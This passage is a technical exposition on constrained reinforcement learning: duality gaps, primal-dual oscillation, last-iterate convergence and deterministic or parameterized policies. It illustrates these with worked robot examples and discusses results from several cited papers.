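Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on a larger task, in which an agent moves within a 10 by 10 square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. They trained the policy for a million iterations without updating any multiplier by the rule above. When they set the first region's multiplier to 5 and the others to zero, the trained agent headed for the first region. They then ran the agent 100 independent times for 200,000 steps each, with η = 0.01 and a multiplier update after every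 step. Every run met all four requirements, and the average shares of time were well above the required minimums.

This supports the first guarantee but not the second. The task had no reward beyond meeting the requirements, and the requirements left half of the agent's time free. Theorem 1 also does not cover updating after every step, because a single step is not an unbiased sample of a policy's long-run behaviour when the policy keeps changing. An appendix replaces the assumption of unbiased samples with sufficiently long epochs and a technical condition on the dual function, but this adds a further loss in reward. The experiment therefore suggests that the method works with much shorter epochs than the theory covers.

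### One draw for the whole run

The four behaviours that the agent switches between can also form an episode mixture. Suppose that the agent starts in R0 and draws one of them at random for the entire run, with these probabilities:

| Policy | Probability | Share of R0 | Share of R1 | Share of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Alternate between R0 and R2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
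| Stay in R1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in R2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the draw | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The averages are optimal and meet both requirements. But whichever policy the agent draws, it never visits one of the two regions it is supposed to monitor, so every run breaks a requirement, however long it lasts.

The fair-coin policy has the same averages, but it meets the requirements in every long run with probability one. Under this policy the agent can reach every region from every other, so the share of time it spends in each region converges to one third within a single run. Short gaps in coverage still occur. Starting from R0, the agent has about a 1% chance of not visiting R2 in the next 20 steps.

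The state-augmented agent uses the same four behaviours as the mixture, and in the same proportions if it treats R1 and R2 equally. However, it switches behaviours within a run in response to the shortfall so far.

The conversion formula from the previous section turns the mixture into the fair-coin policy. Averaged over the draw, the agent spends 1/6 of its steps in R1 choosing to stay and 1/6 in R1 choosing to leave, so the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for staying. Averaging the four policies' action probabilities would not work. Only one of the four, with a weight of 1/6, makes the agent stay in R1, so the averaged policy stays with probability 1/6. Under that policy, the agent spends 5/11 of its steps in R0 in the long run and 3/11 (about 27%) in each of the others, but the task requires 33%.

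This affects Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' claim that an agent can average the policies it has used, draw its actions from that average, and keep the same long-run guarantees. The claim is correct if the agent averages occupancy measures, but their formula averages the policies themselves. They add that storing the whole sequence of policies is impractical when each one is a large set of learned parameters.

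### Why training oscillates

State augmentation addresses a difficulty that also affects ordinary training. A primal-dual method adjusts the policy in small steps that increase the Lagrangian, while adjusting the multiplier according to the constraint violation. Designers would like to stop training at some point and deploy the latest policy.

The delivery robot shows what goes wrong. Let p be the probability of route C, with route A taken otherwise, and let the budget be 0.5. The Lagrangian is

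L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.5),

so the algorithm changes p in proportion to 6 − λ and changes λ in proportion to p − 0.5. The solution is p = 0.5 and λ = 6. Suppose training reaches p = 0.5 while λ is still 5. Expected cost is exactly on budget, so λ stays where it is, but the price is too low and p goes on rising. Cost now exceeds the budget and λ begins to climb. By the time λ gets to 6, p is well above 0.5, so λ continues past 6 and eventually pushes p down through 0.5 and out the other side.

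With very small steps, the pair (p, λ) circles the solution indefinitely. With simultaneous steps of size η, its squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each step, until p reaches 0 or 1. Over a full cycle λ returns to its starting value, so p must average 0.5. The average cost over training is therefore on budget, but the cost of the policy when training stops may be far above or below it.

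Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring task for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each, and the policy was still switching between extremes at the end. At one point λ₁ rose above 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not change until about rollout 390,000, because the algorithm had to relearn the best behaviour for the new multiplier. A state-augmented agent has already learned both behaviours and switches immediately. They attribute the larger temporary violations of the primal-dual method to this delay. Their comparison also used a multiplier step 200 times smaller for the primal-dual method, which would increase the violations too.

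Researchers usually prove that these methods are nearly optimal on average over training. The average may be over the rewards and costs of the successive policies, or over a mixture that draws one stored policy at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that such a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and satisfies the constraint only in expectation over the draw. A single stored policy may violate it by a large amount. A last-iterate guarantee instead covers the final policy.

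### Making the last policy converge

Regularization gives the final policy a target to converge to. The algorithm adds a small bonus to the objective for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This bonus breaks the tie between policies at the correct multiplier. Many methods also penalize large multipliers, and this penalty damps the cycling.

In a test problem from Lu and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, and the second earns 1 unit of another quantity, whose average must be at least 0.7. The best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. The correct multiplier is 1, which makes both actions worth the same, so the agent is again indifferent between all policies.

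With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy at price λ takes the first action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

Each value of λ now selects exactly one policy, and p falls smoothly as λ rises instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The response is still steep. With τ = 0.01, p is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.3 at about λ = 1.008. A smaller τ distorts the problem less but makes the response steeper, so the algorithm must take smaller steps to avoid overshooting. Regularized methods therefore need more iterations to reach higher accuracy.

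The term that discourages large multipliers, which has weight μ, makes the multiplier λ stop moving while the constraint is still short by μλ. With μ = 0.01, the policy settles at p ≈ 0.31, and the second quantity averages about 0.69. Lu and colleagues used these values of τ and μ in a demonstration where their method converged but a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating.

The entropy bonus causes no distortion in the monitoring task because the agent has two available actions in every region, so the policy with the highest entropy is the fair-coin policy, which is also optimal. If the required shares were unequal, the optimal policy would not be uniform, and the multipliers would have to shift to compensate. The formal results below are for discounted totals, whereas the monitoring task uses long-run averages.

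In 2023, Ding, Wei and colleagues proved convergence for a regularized method that updates the policy and the multiplier together, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the final policy's reward within ε of the optimum with a constraint violation of at most ε. It also requires every action to have a minimum probability.

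Lu and colleagues improve on this rate. Their algorithm makes K policy updates for each multiplier update. After training, it solves the regularized problem again at the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy. The table shows how each method's computation grows, again up to logarithmic factors.

| Method | Computation grows as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
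| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 with an accurate starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | About 11 times |
| Lu and colleagues, near-exact solution at each multiplier | 1/ε² | 4 times |

All four results assume Slater's condition, and the rates shown are for exact policy evaluation. The rates omit constants that depend on the discount factor and the amount of slack, so they cannot be used to predict how long a particular problem will take to solve.

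The two papers disagree about another assumption. Many earlier analyses required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, which is unrealistic for a robot that always starts at its depot. Ding and colleagues state that their regularized method does not need this assumption, but Lu and colleagues list that method among those that do and say their own does not. Lu and colleagues compared six methods on two grid tasks, with 21 and 25 states, and theirs converged fastest. However, every state was equally likely to be the starting state in those experiments, so they do not test the advantage of dropping the assumption.

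Ding and colleagues also propose a method that adds no regularization and therefore no bias. At each iteration, it predicts the next policy and multiplier, then takes the step using the gradients at the predicted point, which counteracts overshooting. The distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit states with the same frequencies and that every state is a possible start. This factor depends on the problem, and the guaranteed progress per iteration can be extremely small.

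In the main experiment, this method reached the highest reward of the four compared. The regularized method, with τ = 0.08, settled at a slightly lower reward. Both satisfied the constraint at the end, but the final policy of a standard primal-dual method violated it.

Where even a small violation is unacceptable, the designer can train against a stricter requirement than the real one. Ding and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, tightening the constraint by some margin makes the final policy satisfy the original constraint exactly while keeping its reward within ε of the optimum. In the two-action problem, requiring 0.711 instead of 0.7 would be enough. The designer can calculate that margin because the problem has a known solution, but in a larger task the designer has to estimate the bias to set the margin.

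## Deterministic policies and the trade-offs no multiplier selects

Some operators cannot let an agent act at random, even if it would gain on average. *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan) notes that agents that randomize are hard to coordinate with one another, that aviation rules may forbid random choices, and that random choices are harder to explain. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) adds the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. These operators must choose among deterministic policies, a class the zero-gap theorem does not cover.

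### The three routes without a coin

Suppose the delivery robot must always take the same route, with a budget of 0.5. Its Lagrangian is 4 + 0.5λ on route A, 6 on route B and 10 − 0.5λ on route C. The multiplier drops out for B because B uses exactly the budget. The upper bound at price λ is therefore

d(λ) = max(4 + 0.5λ, 6, 10 − 0.5λ).

The first term rises with λ and the last one falls. Both equal 7 at λ = 6, so the dual value is 7. The best permitted route is B, with a reward of 6, so the duality gap is 1.

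| λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route that maximizes the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | C |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 7.5 | C |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | A or C |
| 7 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 | A |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | A |

No other value of λ would select B, because B does at least as well as A only if λ is at most 4, and at least as well as C only if λ is at least 8. B is therefore an unsupported point. On the graph of reward against cost, the duality gap is the 1 unit by which B lies below the line from A to C. If B earned 8 instead of 6, it would lie above the line, and any λ between 4 and 8 would select it. Drawing A or C at random before each delivery would earn that extra unit, but this operator has ruled that out.

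An algorithm that adjusts λ during training will never settle on B, because it only switches between routes A and C as λ crosses 6. Unlike in the monitoring task, combining the policies for A and C cannot produce the optimal policy.

The best policy can be supported even when there is a duality gap. Schmalz and Trevizan describe a journey with three possible speeds, where the aim is to spend as little money as possible while using at most 5 units each of fuel and time.

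| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Travelling slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4 costs 2.6 on average and meets both limits in expectation, although each speed alone breaks one of them. Medium is the only speed that meets both, and it costs 7. Because this is a minimization problem, the dual value of 2.6 is a lower bound, and the duality gap is 7 − 2.6 = 4.4. The multipliers that give this bound are 0 for fuel and 0.8 for time, and medium has the highest total of the three speeds under them. With multipliers of 9 for fuel and 15 for time, however, medium has the lowest total, at 112 against 115 for slow and 116 for fast. A designer who only solves the dual problem therefore misses medium. Trying a wide range of multipliers would find it, but no range would find its counterpart among the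 three delivery routes.

### How the price misleads

The optimal multiplier of 6 suggests that each extra unit of budget is worth 6 units of reward. The table compares this with the change in reward when the operator moves the budget away from 0.5 and picks the best single route for the new budget.

| New budget | Change in reward at a price of 6 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −2 |
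| 0.49 | −0.06 | −2 |
| 0.9 | +2.4 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | +4 |

A regulator who knew only the price might tighten the limit to 0.49, expecting the operator to lose almost nothing and harm to fall by 0.01. The operator would instead have to give up route B and lose a third of its reward, and harm would fall by 0.5. An operator could also use the price to argue for raising the limit to 0.9, although the robot would stay on route B.

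Designers often show stakeholders a frontier instead of a single value of λ, and they often trace it by solving the penalized problem at many values. For this robot, the chart has only two points, A and C. Someone who sees only those points would conclude that they must choose between no harm and a harm of 1. Under a limit of 0.5, they would accept route A and forgo 2 units of reward, or press for a limit of 1 because nothing useful seems to lie in between. If a line joins the points, the chart shows a reward of 7 at a limit of 0.5, which no single route can earn. Neither version shows that the best single route within that limit earns 6.

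Route B is the best route when harm must stay within the budget, because route C is then unavailable and B is better than A by 2 units. A budget usually represents a limit of this kind, such as a legal limit or a judgement that harm above a certain level is unacceptable whatever the reward. If each unit of harm instead had a fixed value v in units of reward, the best choice would be the route with the highest R − vC. That is never B, for the same reason that no λ selects it, so a designer who can state such a value loses nothing by using it as λ.

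### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

With three routes, the operator can check each one. A larger problem has too many deterministic policies to check, since 40 states with two actions each already allow about a trillion. The linear program for randomized policies avoids checking them one by one, but its solution usually has to randomize in one state. McMahan traces the proof that the deterministic problem is NP-hard to Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000).

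A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and deciding whether a map has one is a classic NP-hard problem. The connection with CMDPs is easy to see. Suppose there are n towns, and the agent always leaves a given town by the same road. Either it never returns to its starting town, or it returns every k steps, where k is at most n. In the second case, its discounted number of visits to the starting town is

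1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵏ).

The discounted number of visits to the starting town falls as the loop length k grows, and it equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the agent visits every town before it returns. Suppose we want the deterministic policy with the fewest visits, subject to a minimum of 1/(1 − γⁿ). If the map has a Hamiltonian cycle, the best policy makes exactly that many visits. Otherwise it makes more, or no policy meets the constraint. One objective and one constraint are therefore enough to encode the Hamiltonian cycle problem. An agent that may randomize can often reach the same number by combining short loops with trips that never return, so its result doesn't show whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

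A second source of hardness is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a CMDP in which the agent takes or leaves each item in turn. For the robot, the items could be shortcuts along a longer trip. Suppose a shortcut through the park adds 7 to the reward and 0.6 to expected harm, while shortcuts past the school and past the station each add 5 to the reward and 0.5 to expected harm. With a harm budget of 1, the best choice is the school and the station, for a total reward of 10.

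No multiplier selects this combination. With multiplier λ, the robot takes every shortcut whose reward per unit of harm exceeds λ. This ratio is about 11.7 for the park and 10 for the other two, so any λ low enough to include the school also includes the park. When λ is above 10, the robot takes at most the park shortcut, and when λ is below 10, it takes all three and exceeds the budget. The dual value is 11, which a randomizing robot could attain by always crossing the park and passing the school 80% of the time. The randomized problem is easy because a fraction of a shortcut can fill the rest of the budget, whereas a deterministic robot has to consider which whole shortcuts fit together.

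Additional budgets make the problem harder. McMahan notes that with two limits on expected cost, it is NP-hard to find any deterministic policy that satisfies both, even if its reward is ignored.

### Exact search with whole-number variables

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers can handle many practical problems exactly. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduced the search to a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In Schmalz and Trevizan's restatement, the program keeps the flow constraints and the budget and adds a switch Δ(s, a), equal to 0 or 1, for each pair of state and action:

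Σₐ Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s, and ρ(s, a) ≤ M Δ(s, a) for every pair.

At most one switch can be on in each state, and the agent never takes an action whose switch is off. The constant M must be at least as large as any frequency the best policy produces. The occupancy measure here sums to 1, so M = 1 is enough.

A standard solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives the linear program for randomized policies again. For the three routes, the solution puts half the weight on A and half on C, for a reward of 7. The solver then tries the switch for C both off and on. With the switch off, the best option is B, with a reward of 6. With it on, the robot always takes C and exceeds the budget. The solver can therefore return B with a proof that no permitted policy is better. In larger problems, it branches this way many times and drops any branch whose linear-program bound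 is no better than the best policy found so far. The bound before any branching is the dual value, so a large duality gap tends to mean a long search.

Choosing M is harder when there is no discounting and the agent acts until it reaches a goal. Schmalz and Trevizan show that the linear program Dolgov and Durfee use to compute M can then be unbounded, because an agent might go round a loop forever. If M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or have no solution even though a valid policy exists. If M is very large, rounding errors in the solver can allow small positive frequencies where the switch is off, so the policy is no longer deterministic. They prove that M never has to exceed one over the smallest transition probability raised to the number of non-goal states, and that some problems need an M this large. With ten such states and a smallest probability of 0.1, this bound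 is ten billion. They recommend either raising M in stages until the program has a solution, which then gives a valid M for the final run, or using a solver constraint that allows only one positive frequency in each state. The first method never ends if no policy meets the constraints.

Schmalz and Trevizan also combine the program with a heuristic search that builds up the problem gradually and leaves out states whose cost looks too high to matter. A rival algorithm by Hong and Williams first solves a relaxed problem and then searches from its solution. It works poorly when the relaxed problem is a poor approximation of the original. Schmalz and Trevizan report that their method did best on problems whose constraints were hard to satisfy together.

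### Approximation with a guarantee

A near-optimal deterministic policy is easier to find than the best one. McMahan's 2024 algorithm handles one constraint, such as a limit on expected cost, in a task with a fixed number of steps, H. It finds a policy that satisfies the constraint without any violation and whose reward is within ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

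The algorithm finds the least cost at which the agent can meet a demand v, meaning earn at least v, rather than the most it can earn within a budget. For the three routes, the least cost is 0.5 when v = 6 and 1 when v = 7. The largest demand that fits a budget of 0.5 is therefore 6, and route B meets it. In a longer task, the agent keeps track of how much it still has to earn. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a demand to every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these demands is at least the current demand.

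Choosing the demands is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm therefore processes the next states one at a time and rounds the running total of reward down to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves few totals to compare. Rounding can lose a little reward at each step and each state. With S states, a unit of ε/(H(S + 1) + 1) keeps the total loss below ε. The algorithm does not round costs, so the policy stays within the budget.

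The additive guarantee requires reward magnitudes to be at most polynomial in the problem size. If all rewards are non-negative, another version guarantees at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum and allows much larger rewards. McMahan argues that these conditions are necessary, because with unrestricted rewards the problem could encode knapsack instances that no fast algorithm can solve to within a fixed additive error.

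The additive version runs in polynomial time, but the bound on its running time grows as H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for A actions and rewards of at most 1. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10¹⁵ before constant factors. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests that the result is more useful for understanding the problem than as a practical method.

The policies also differ from those of the mixed-integer program because an agent that remembers its current demand can act differently on two visits to the same state. As the monitoring task showed, this memory can raise the best attainable reward without any random choice.

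McMahan's 2025 algorithm handles any fixed number of constraints, of the same or different types, if costs are polynomially bounded. It gives each future state a budget instead of a demand and rounds costs instead of rewards. Its policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the true budget, but may exceed that budget by up to ε. Halving ε multiplies the bound on running time by 8 with one constraint and by 64 with two. For continuous states, under smoothness conditions on rewards, costs and transitions, the policy may also lose up to ε in reward. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds no budget by more than ε is NP-hard.

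The overshoot matters more on a staircase than on a smooth frontier. To guarantee that the robot stays within a legal limit of 0.5, a designer could run this algorithm with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 0.45. The guaranteed reward is then 4, the best attainable within that budget. The algorithm might still return route B, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. When all randomized policies are allowed, the same safety margin reduces the reward by only 0.3.

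### When noise in the state replaces the coin

Suppose the robot passes a traffic light before choosing its route, and the light is red half the time. "Route C on red, route A on green" is a deterministic policy, because the colour of the light is part of the state. It earns 7 at an expected cost of 0.5, the same as choosing between the two routes by coin toss. With two such lights, independent of each other, a deterministic policy could take route C on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the deliveries. The more finely the state varies by chance, the more closely a deterministic policy can imitate a randomized one.

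Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study the limiting case of atomless problems, in which no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action. A position with continuous random error is an example. They prove that, for discounted totals with bounded rewards and a fixed starting distribution, every policy, including those that randomize or use the whole history, has a deterministic policy with exactly the same expected totals for any finite number of rewards and costs. In a finite problem, by contrast, deterministic policies produce only finitely many combinations of reward and cost.

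The traffic light is convenient for randomising because its colour has no effect on reward or harm, but the theorem also holds when the source of randomness affects both. Let u measure how crowded the town is, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that route C now has a reward of 9 + 2u and a cost of 2u, which average 10 and 1 as before. If the robot takes route C when u is between 1/4 and 3/4, and route A otherwise, it still earns 7 at a cost of 0.5, because the middle half of the values contributes half of C's average reward and half of its average cost. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a division exists for any finite number of quantities when no single value of u has positive probability. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that Lyapunov's theorem is a special case of their result, for a task with a single decision. Long tasks are harder because the choice in one state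 changes how often the agent reaches the others, and because the policy is not allowed to change with time.

Because u carries information here, the robot can do better than use it as a coin flip. Taking route C whenever u is below about 0.71 also has a cost of 0.5, and its reward is about 8.04. A multiplier of about 4.5 selects this policy, with a tie only at the threshold.

Whether the exception applies depends on what is random and when. A robot that always starts from the same depot and chooses its route there has an atom at its starting state, so the gap of 1 remains. A policy that picks a route from the last digits of a sensor reading is only formally deterministic. An outsider could not predict its choice, so it does not address the concerns about explanation and accountability that led operators to ask for deterministic policies.

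In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to show that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies in atomless problems. Their proof works with the attainable pairs of reward and cost. By Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result, deterministic policies attain the same convex set of pairs as all policies, so the frontier is concave. The earlier proof for randomized policies averaged occupancy measures, which does not carry over because the average of two deterministic policies' measures generally belongs to a policy that randomizes. Rozada and colleagues consider atomlessness a mild condition because physical systems usually have continuous disturbances.

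Their algorithm adds penalties on large actions and large multipliers so that the last policy converges instead of cycling. The convergence proof assumes that the penalized long-run value is concave in the action, which excludes many problems in which the agent faces a few distinct options. When the agent has to learn from simulated runs, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε¹⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by about 260,000.

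Rozada and colleagues compared the sample-based version with PGDual, an existing method that adjusts the multiplier without regularization, on two tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy and unknown dynamics had to reach a point on a plane while limiting its speed. Over 40,000 iterations, the new method's oscillations died down and it settled on a policy that met the constraint. PGDual reached a similar average reward, but its results kept varying widely and its policy violated the constraint. The second task was to slow a fluid under a limit on total control effort, and the results followed the same pattern over 10,000 iterations.

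These experiments support the claim about convergence but provide little evidence about the gap, since neither compares the deterministic policy with the best randomized one. Randomization would not have helped in the navigation task. Its dynamics are linear and its penalties convex, so replacing a random action with its average never makes the expected result worse.

### Methods that reach unsupported points

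Where the gap remains, a designer can still find route B by enforcing the budget directly. Solving the problem at a series of budgets, for instance with the mixed-integer program, traces the true staircase one step at a time. This is the ε-constraint method from multi-objective optimization.

Another approach is the one-sided penalty described earlier, which subtracts k for each unit of cost above the budget and gives no credit for unspent budget. Route A then no longer beats B when k is large. Routes A, B and C are worth 4, 6 and 10 − 0.5k, so any k above 8 selects B. A line with a bend at the budget can touch the staircase at B without passing below A or C, which no straight line can do. But the required k may be very large. If a fourth route earned 9 at a cost of 0.501, k would have to exceed 3,000 to select B.

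Chebyshev scalarization measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point in reward and cost, and minimizes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls. The routes' scores below use an ideal reward of 10, an ideal cost of 0 and a weight w on cost.

| Route | Shortfall in reward | Weighted cost | Larger of the two at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0.5w | 4 |
| C | 0 | w | 8 |

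Route B has the lowest score for every w between 4 and 12. The Pascoletti–Serafini method starts from a reference point and moves in a chosen direction for as long as some attainable point is at least as good on every objective. If the reference point has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0, and the direction raises reward while holding cost fixed, the method stops at a reward of 6, on route B. Maximizing reward under a budget is therefore a special case of this method.

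Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization*, extend this method to the whole boundary of a non-convex region, including inner parts such as the edge of a hole. The standard method pushes an infinitely long cone through the region, and at an inner edge that cone runs into the far side. So they cut the cone off at a fixed radius and limit how far it can travel. They accept a stopping point only if the cone would still stop there under a slightly higher limit, since otherwise the limit may have stopped it in the interior. They prove, as their main theorem, that the points found this way are exactly the boundary, provided that the region has no inward-pointing corners that are too sharp.

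Ma and colleagues name constrained reinforcement learning as an application of the extension, because the set of feasible policies can be far from convex. But the extension adds little for a reward–cost frontier. The best trade-offs all lie on the side of the region that faces higher reward and lower cost, and they acknowledge that the original method already reaches every such point.

None of these methods avoids the computational difficulty. A Chebyshev score, like a one-sided penalty, does not split into a sum of per-step terms. A fast algorithm that solved the Pascoletti–Serafini problem for deterministic policies from every reference point would also solve the budget problem, which is NP-hard.

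## Policies of limited form and the gap they create

Most learned controllers can randomize, so the previous section's restriction does not apply to them. But they come from a family with a fixed set of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Each parameter vector θ gives one policy π_θ, and training searches for a good θ.

The zero-gap proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies and then uses the stationary policy that produces the average. A limited policy family may have no parameter setting that gives this policy, even if its policies can randomize.

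### A robot that cannot tell two steps apart

Suppose a robot chooses twice between a safe action and a risky one. Each risky action adds 0.5 to the expected cost, which measures harm. The robot earns a reward of 10 only if it takes the risky action both times, as with a shortcut that is useless unless completed. Its controller receives the same input at both steps, so it takes the risky action with the same probability x each time. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.5x + 0.5x = x and the expected reward is 10x².

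The frontier is therefore F(b) = 10b² for budgets between 0 and 1, which is convex rather than concave. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy of this form has x = 0.5 and earns 2.5. Its Lagrangian, 10x² − λ(x − 0.5), is U-shaped in x, so its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1.

| λ | Lagrangian at x = 0 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 1 | Best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
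| 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The dual value is 5, attained at λ = 10, and the duality gap is 2.5. At this multiplier, x = 0.5 is the worst choice. Every policy with x strictly between 0 and 1 is an unsupported point, so varying the multiplier finds only the two ends of the frontier.

Gradient-based training can appear to succeed at an unstable point. At x = 0.5 and λ = 10, the slope of the Lagrangian in x is 20x − λ = 0 and the robot is exactly on budget, so neither the policy nor the multiplier changes. This satisfies a convergence guarantee that requires only that the updates vanish. The point is unstable because the Lagrangian rises in both directions from x = 0.5, so any small disturbance sends x towards 0 or 1.

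A robot that remembers its first action can earn twice as much. It takes the risky action with probability 0.5 at the first step and then repeats whatever it did, for a reward of 5 at a cost of 0.5. Knowing only which step it is on would not help, because the robot still couldn't tell whether it had already started the shortcut. It could take the risky action with probability p at the first step and q at the second, with cost (p + q)/2 and reward 10pq, but the best choice within the budget would still be p = q = 0.5.

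In terms of occupancy measures, the forgetful robot has to satisfy an extra equation. Write s₁ for the first step and s₂ for any one of the situations it can face at the second. The probability of the risky action must be the same in both, so

ρ(s₁, risky) ρ(s₂) = ρ(s₂, risky) ρ(s₁).

This equation multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) proves more generally that, for memoryless agents that see only part of the state, the reward is still linear in the frequencies but the constraints are polynomials. The set of attainable frequencies is in general not convex, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) explains, although one can cut it into convex pieces. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon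 POMDPs* (2021) notes that even without a budget, such problems can have local optima that are worse than the best policy.

### Averaging parameters does not mix behaviour

A designer with two trained policies might try to get behaviour in between by averaging their parameters. Suppose the forgetful robot has one parameter θ, with x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The table compares averaging two values of θ with choosing between the two policies by a fair coin toss before each episode.

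| Two values of θ | Coin toss: cost | Coin toss: reward | Averaged θ | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 4 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| −4 and 8 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 2 | 0.88 | 7.8 |

Averaging loses almost half of the reward in the first row and raises the cost far above that of the coin toss in the second. The parameter 8 gives almost the same behaviour as 4, since both make the risky action nearly certain, but it shifts the average much further. Two large networks can also behave identically but have their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights may then produce a network that behaves differently from both.

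Averaging the action probabilities also fails, since the average of x = 0 and x = 1 is x = 0.5. Only the coin toss reaches the better trade-off, because it makes both risky actions occur in the same episodes.

### A bound for nearly universal policies

Theorem 2 of Paternain and colleagues extends their zero-gap result to parameterized policies that can imitate every other policy closely. They call a parameterization ε-universal if, for every policy π, some θ satisfies

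Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. The left-hand side is 0 when the two policies agree in that state and 2 when they never take the same action.

Let F(b) be the best reward within the budget over all policies, and let D_θ(b) be the dual value when only parameterized policies are available. For one constraint, the theorem gives

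F(b) ≥ D_θ(b) ≥ F(b) − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ).

B_r and B_c are the largest magnitudes of the reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With several constraints, the sum of the multipliers replaces λ_ε. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the multipliers sum to 5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The permitted loss is then (1 + 5) × 0.01/0.01 = 6, while total reward can reach 100.

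However, the printed bound is too small because its proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The proof first shows that an error of ε in the action probabilities changes the occupancy measure by at most ε/(1 − γ), since a wrong action also changes which states the agent sees later. The occupancy measure sums to 1, so converting it into a total reward requires dividing by 1 − γ again. With this correction, the bound on the loss in the example rises from 6 to 600, which is no restriction on a scale of 100. Bringing it back to 6 would require an ε of 0.0001.

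An example shows that the missing factor matters. An agent walks a narrow path, earning 1 for every step on it and nothing after falling off. Its network cannot give either of its two actions a probability below 0.005, so it is ε-universal with ε = 0.01. The budget is loose enough that the multiplier is zero. The printed bound then limits the loss to 1, but the agent earns only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 67 instead of 100. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) includes a similar bound on how much a change of policy can alter total reward, and that bound does divide by (1 − γ)².

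Even the corrected theorem compares D_θ(b) only with F(b), the best reward over all policies, and not with F_θ(b), the best reward that a parameterized policy can earn. For the forgetful robot, D_θ and F both equal 5, so the theorem's conclusion holds with no loss, yet the best policy the robot can use earns 2.5. Paternain and colleagues write that there is "almost no price to pay" for the parameterization, but a dual value close to the unrestricted optimum does not show that any permitted policy earns close to that optimum.

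The two values agree because, as noted earlier, some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian. If the limited family contains these maximizing policies, its dual value must equal the unrestricted optimum, however few policies it has between them, as with the three delivery routes.

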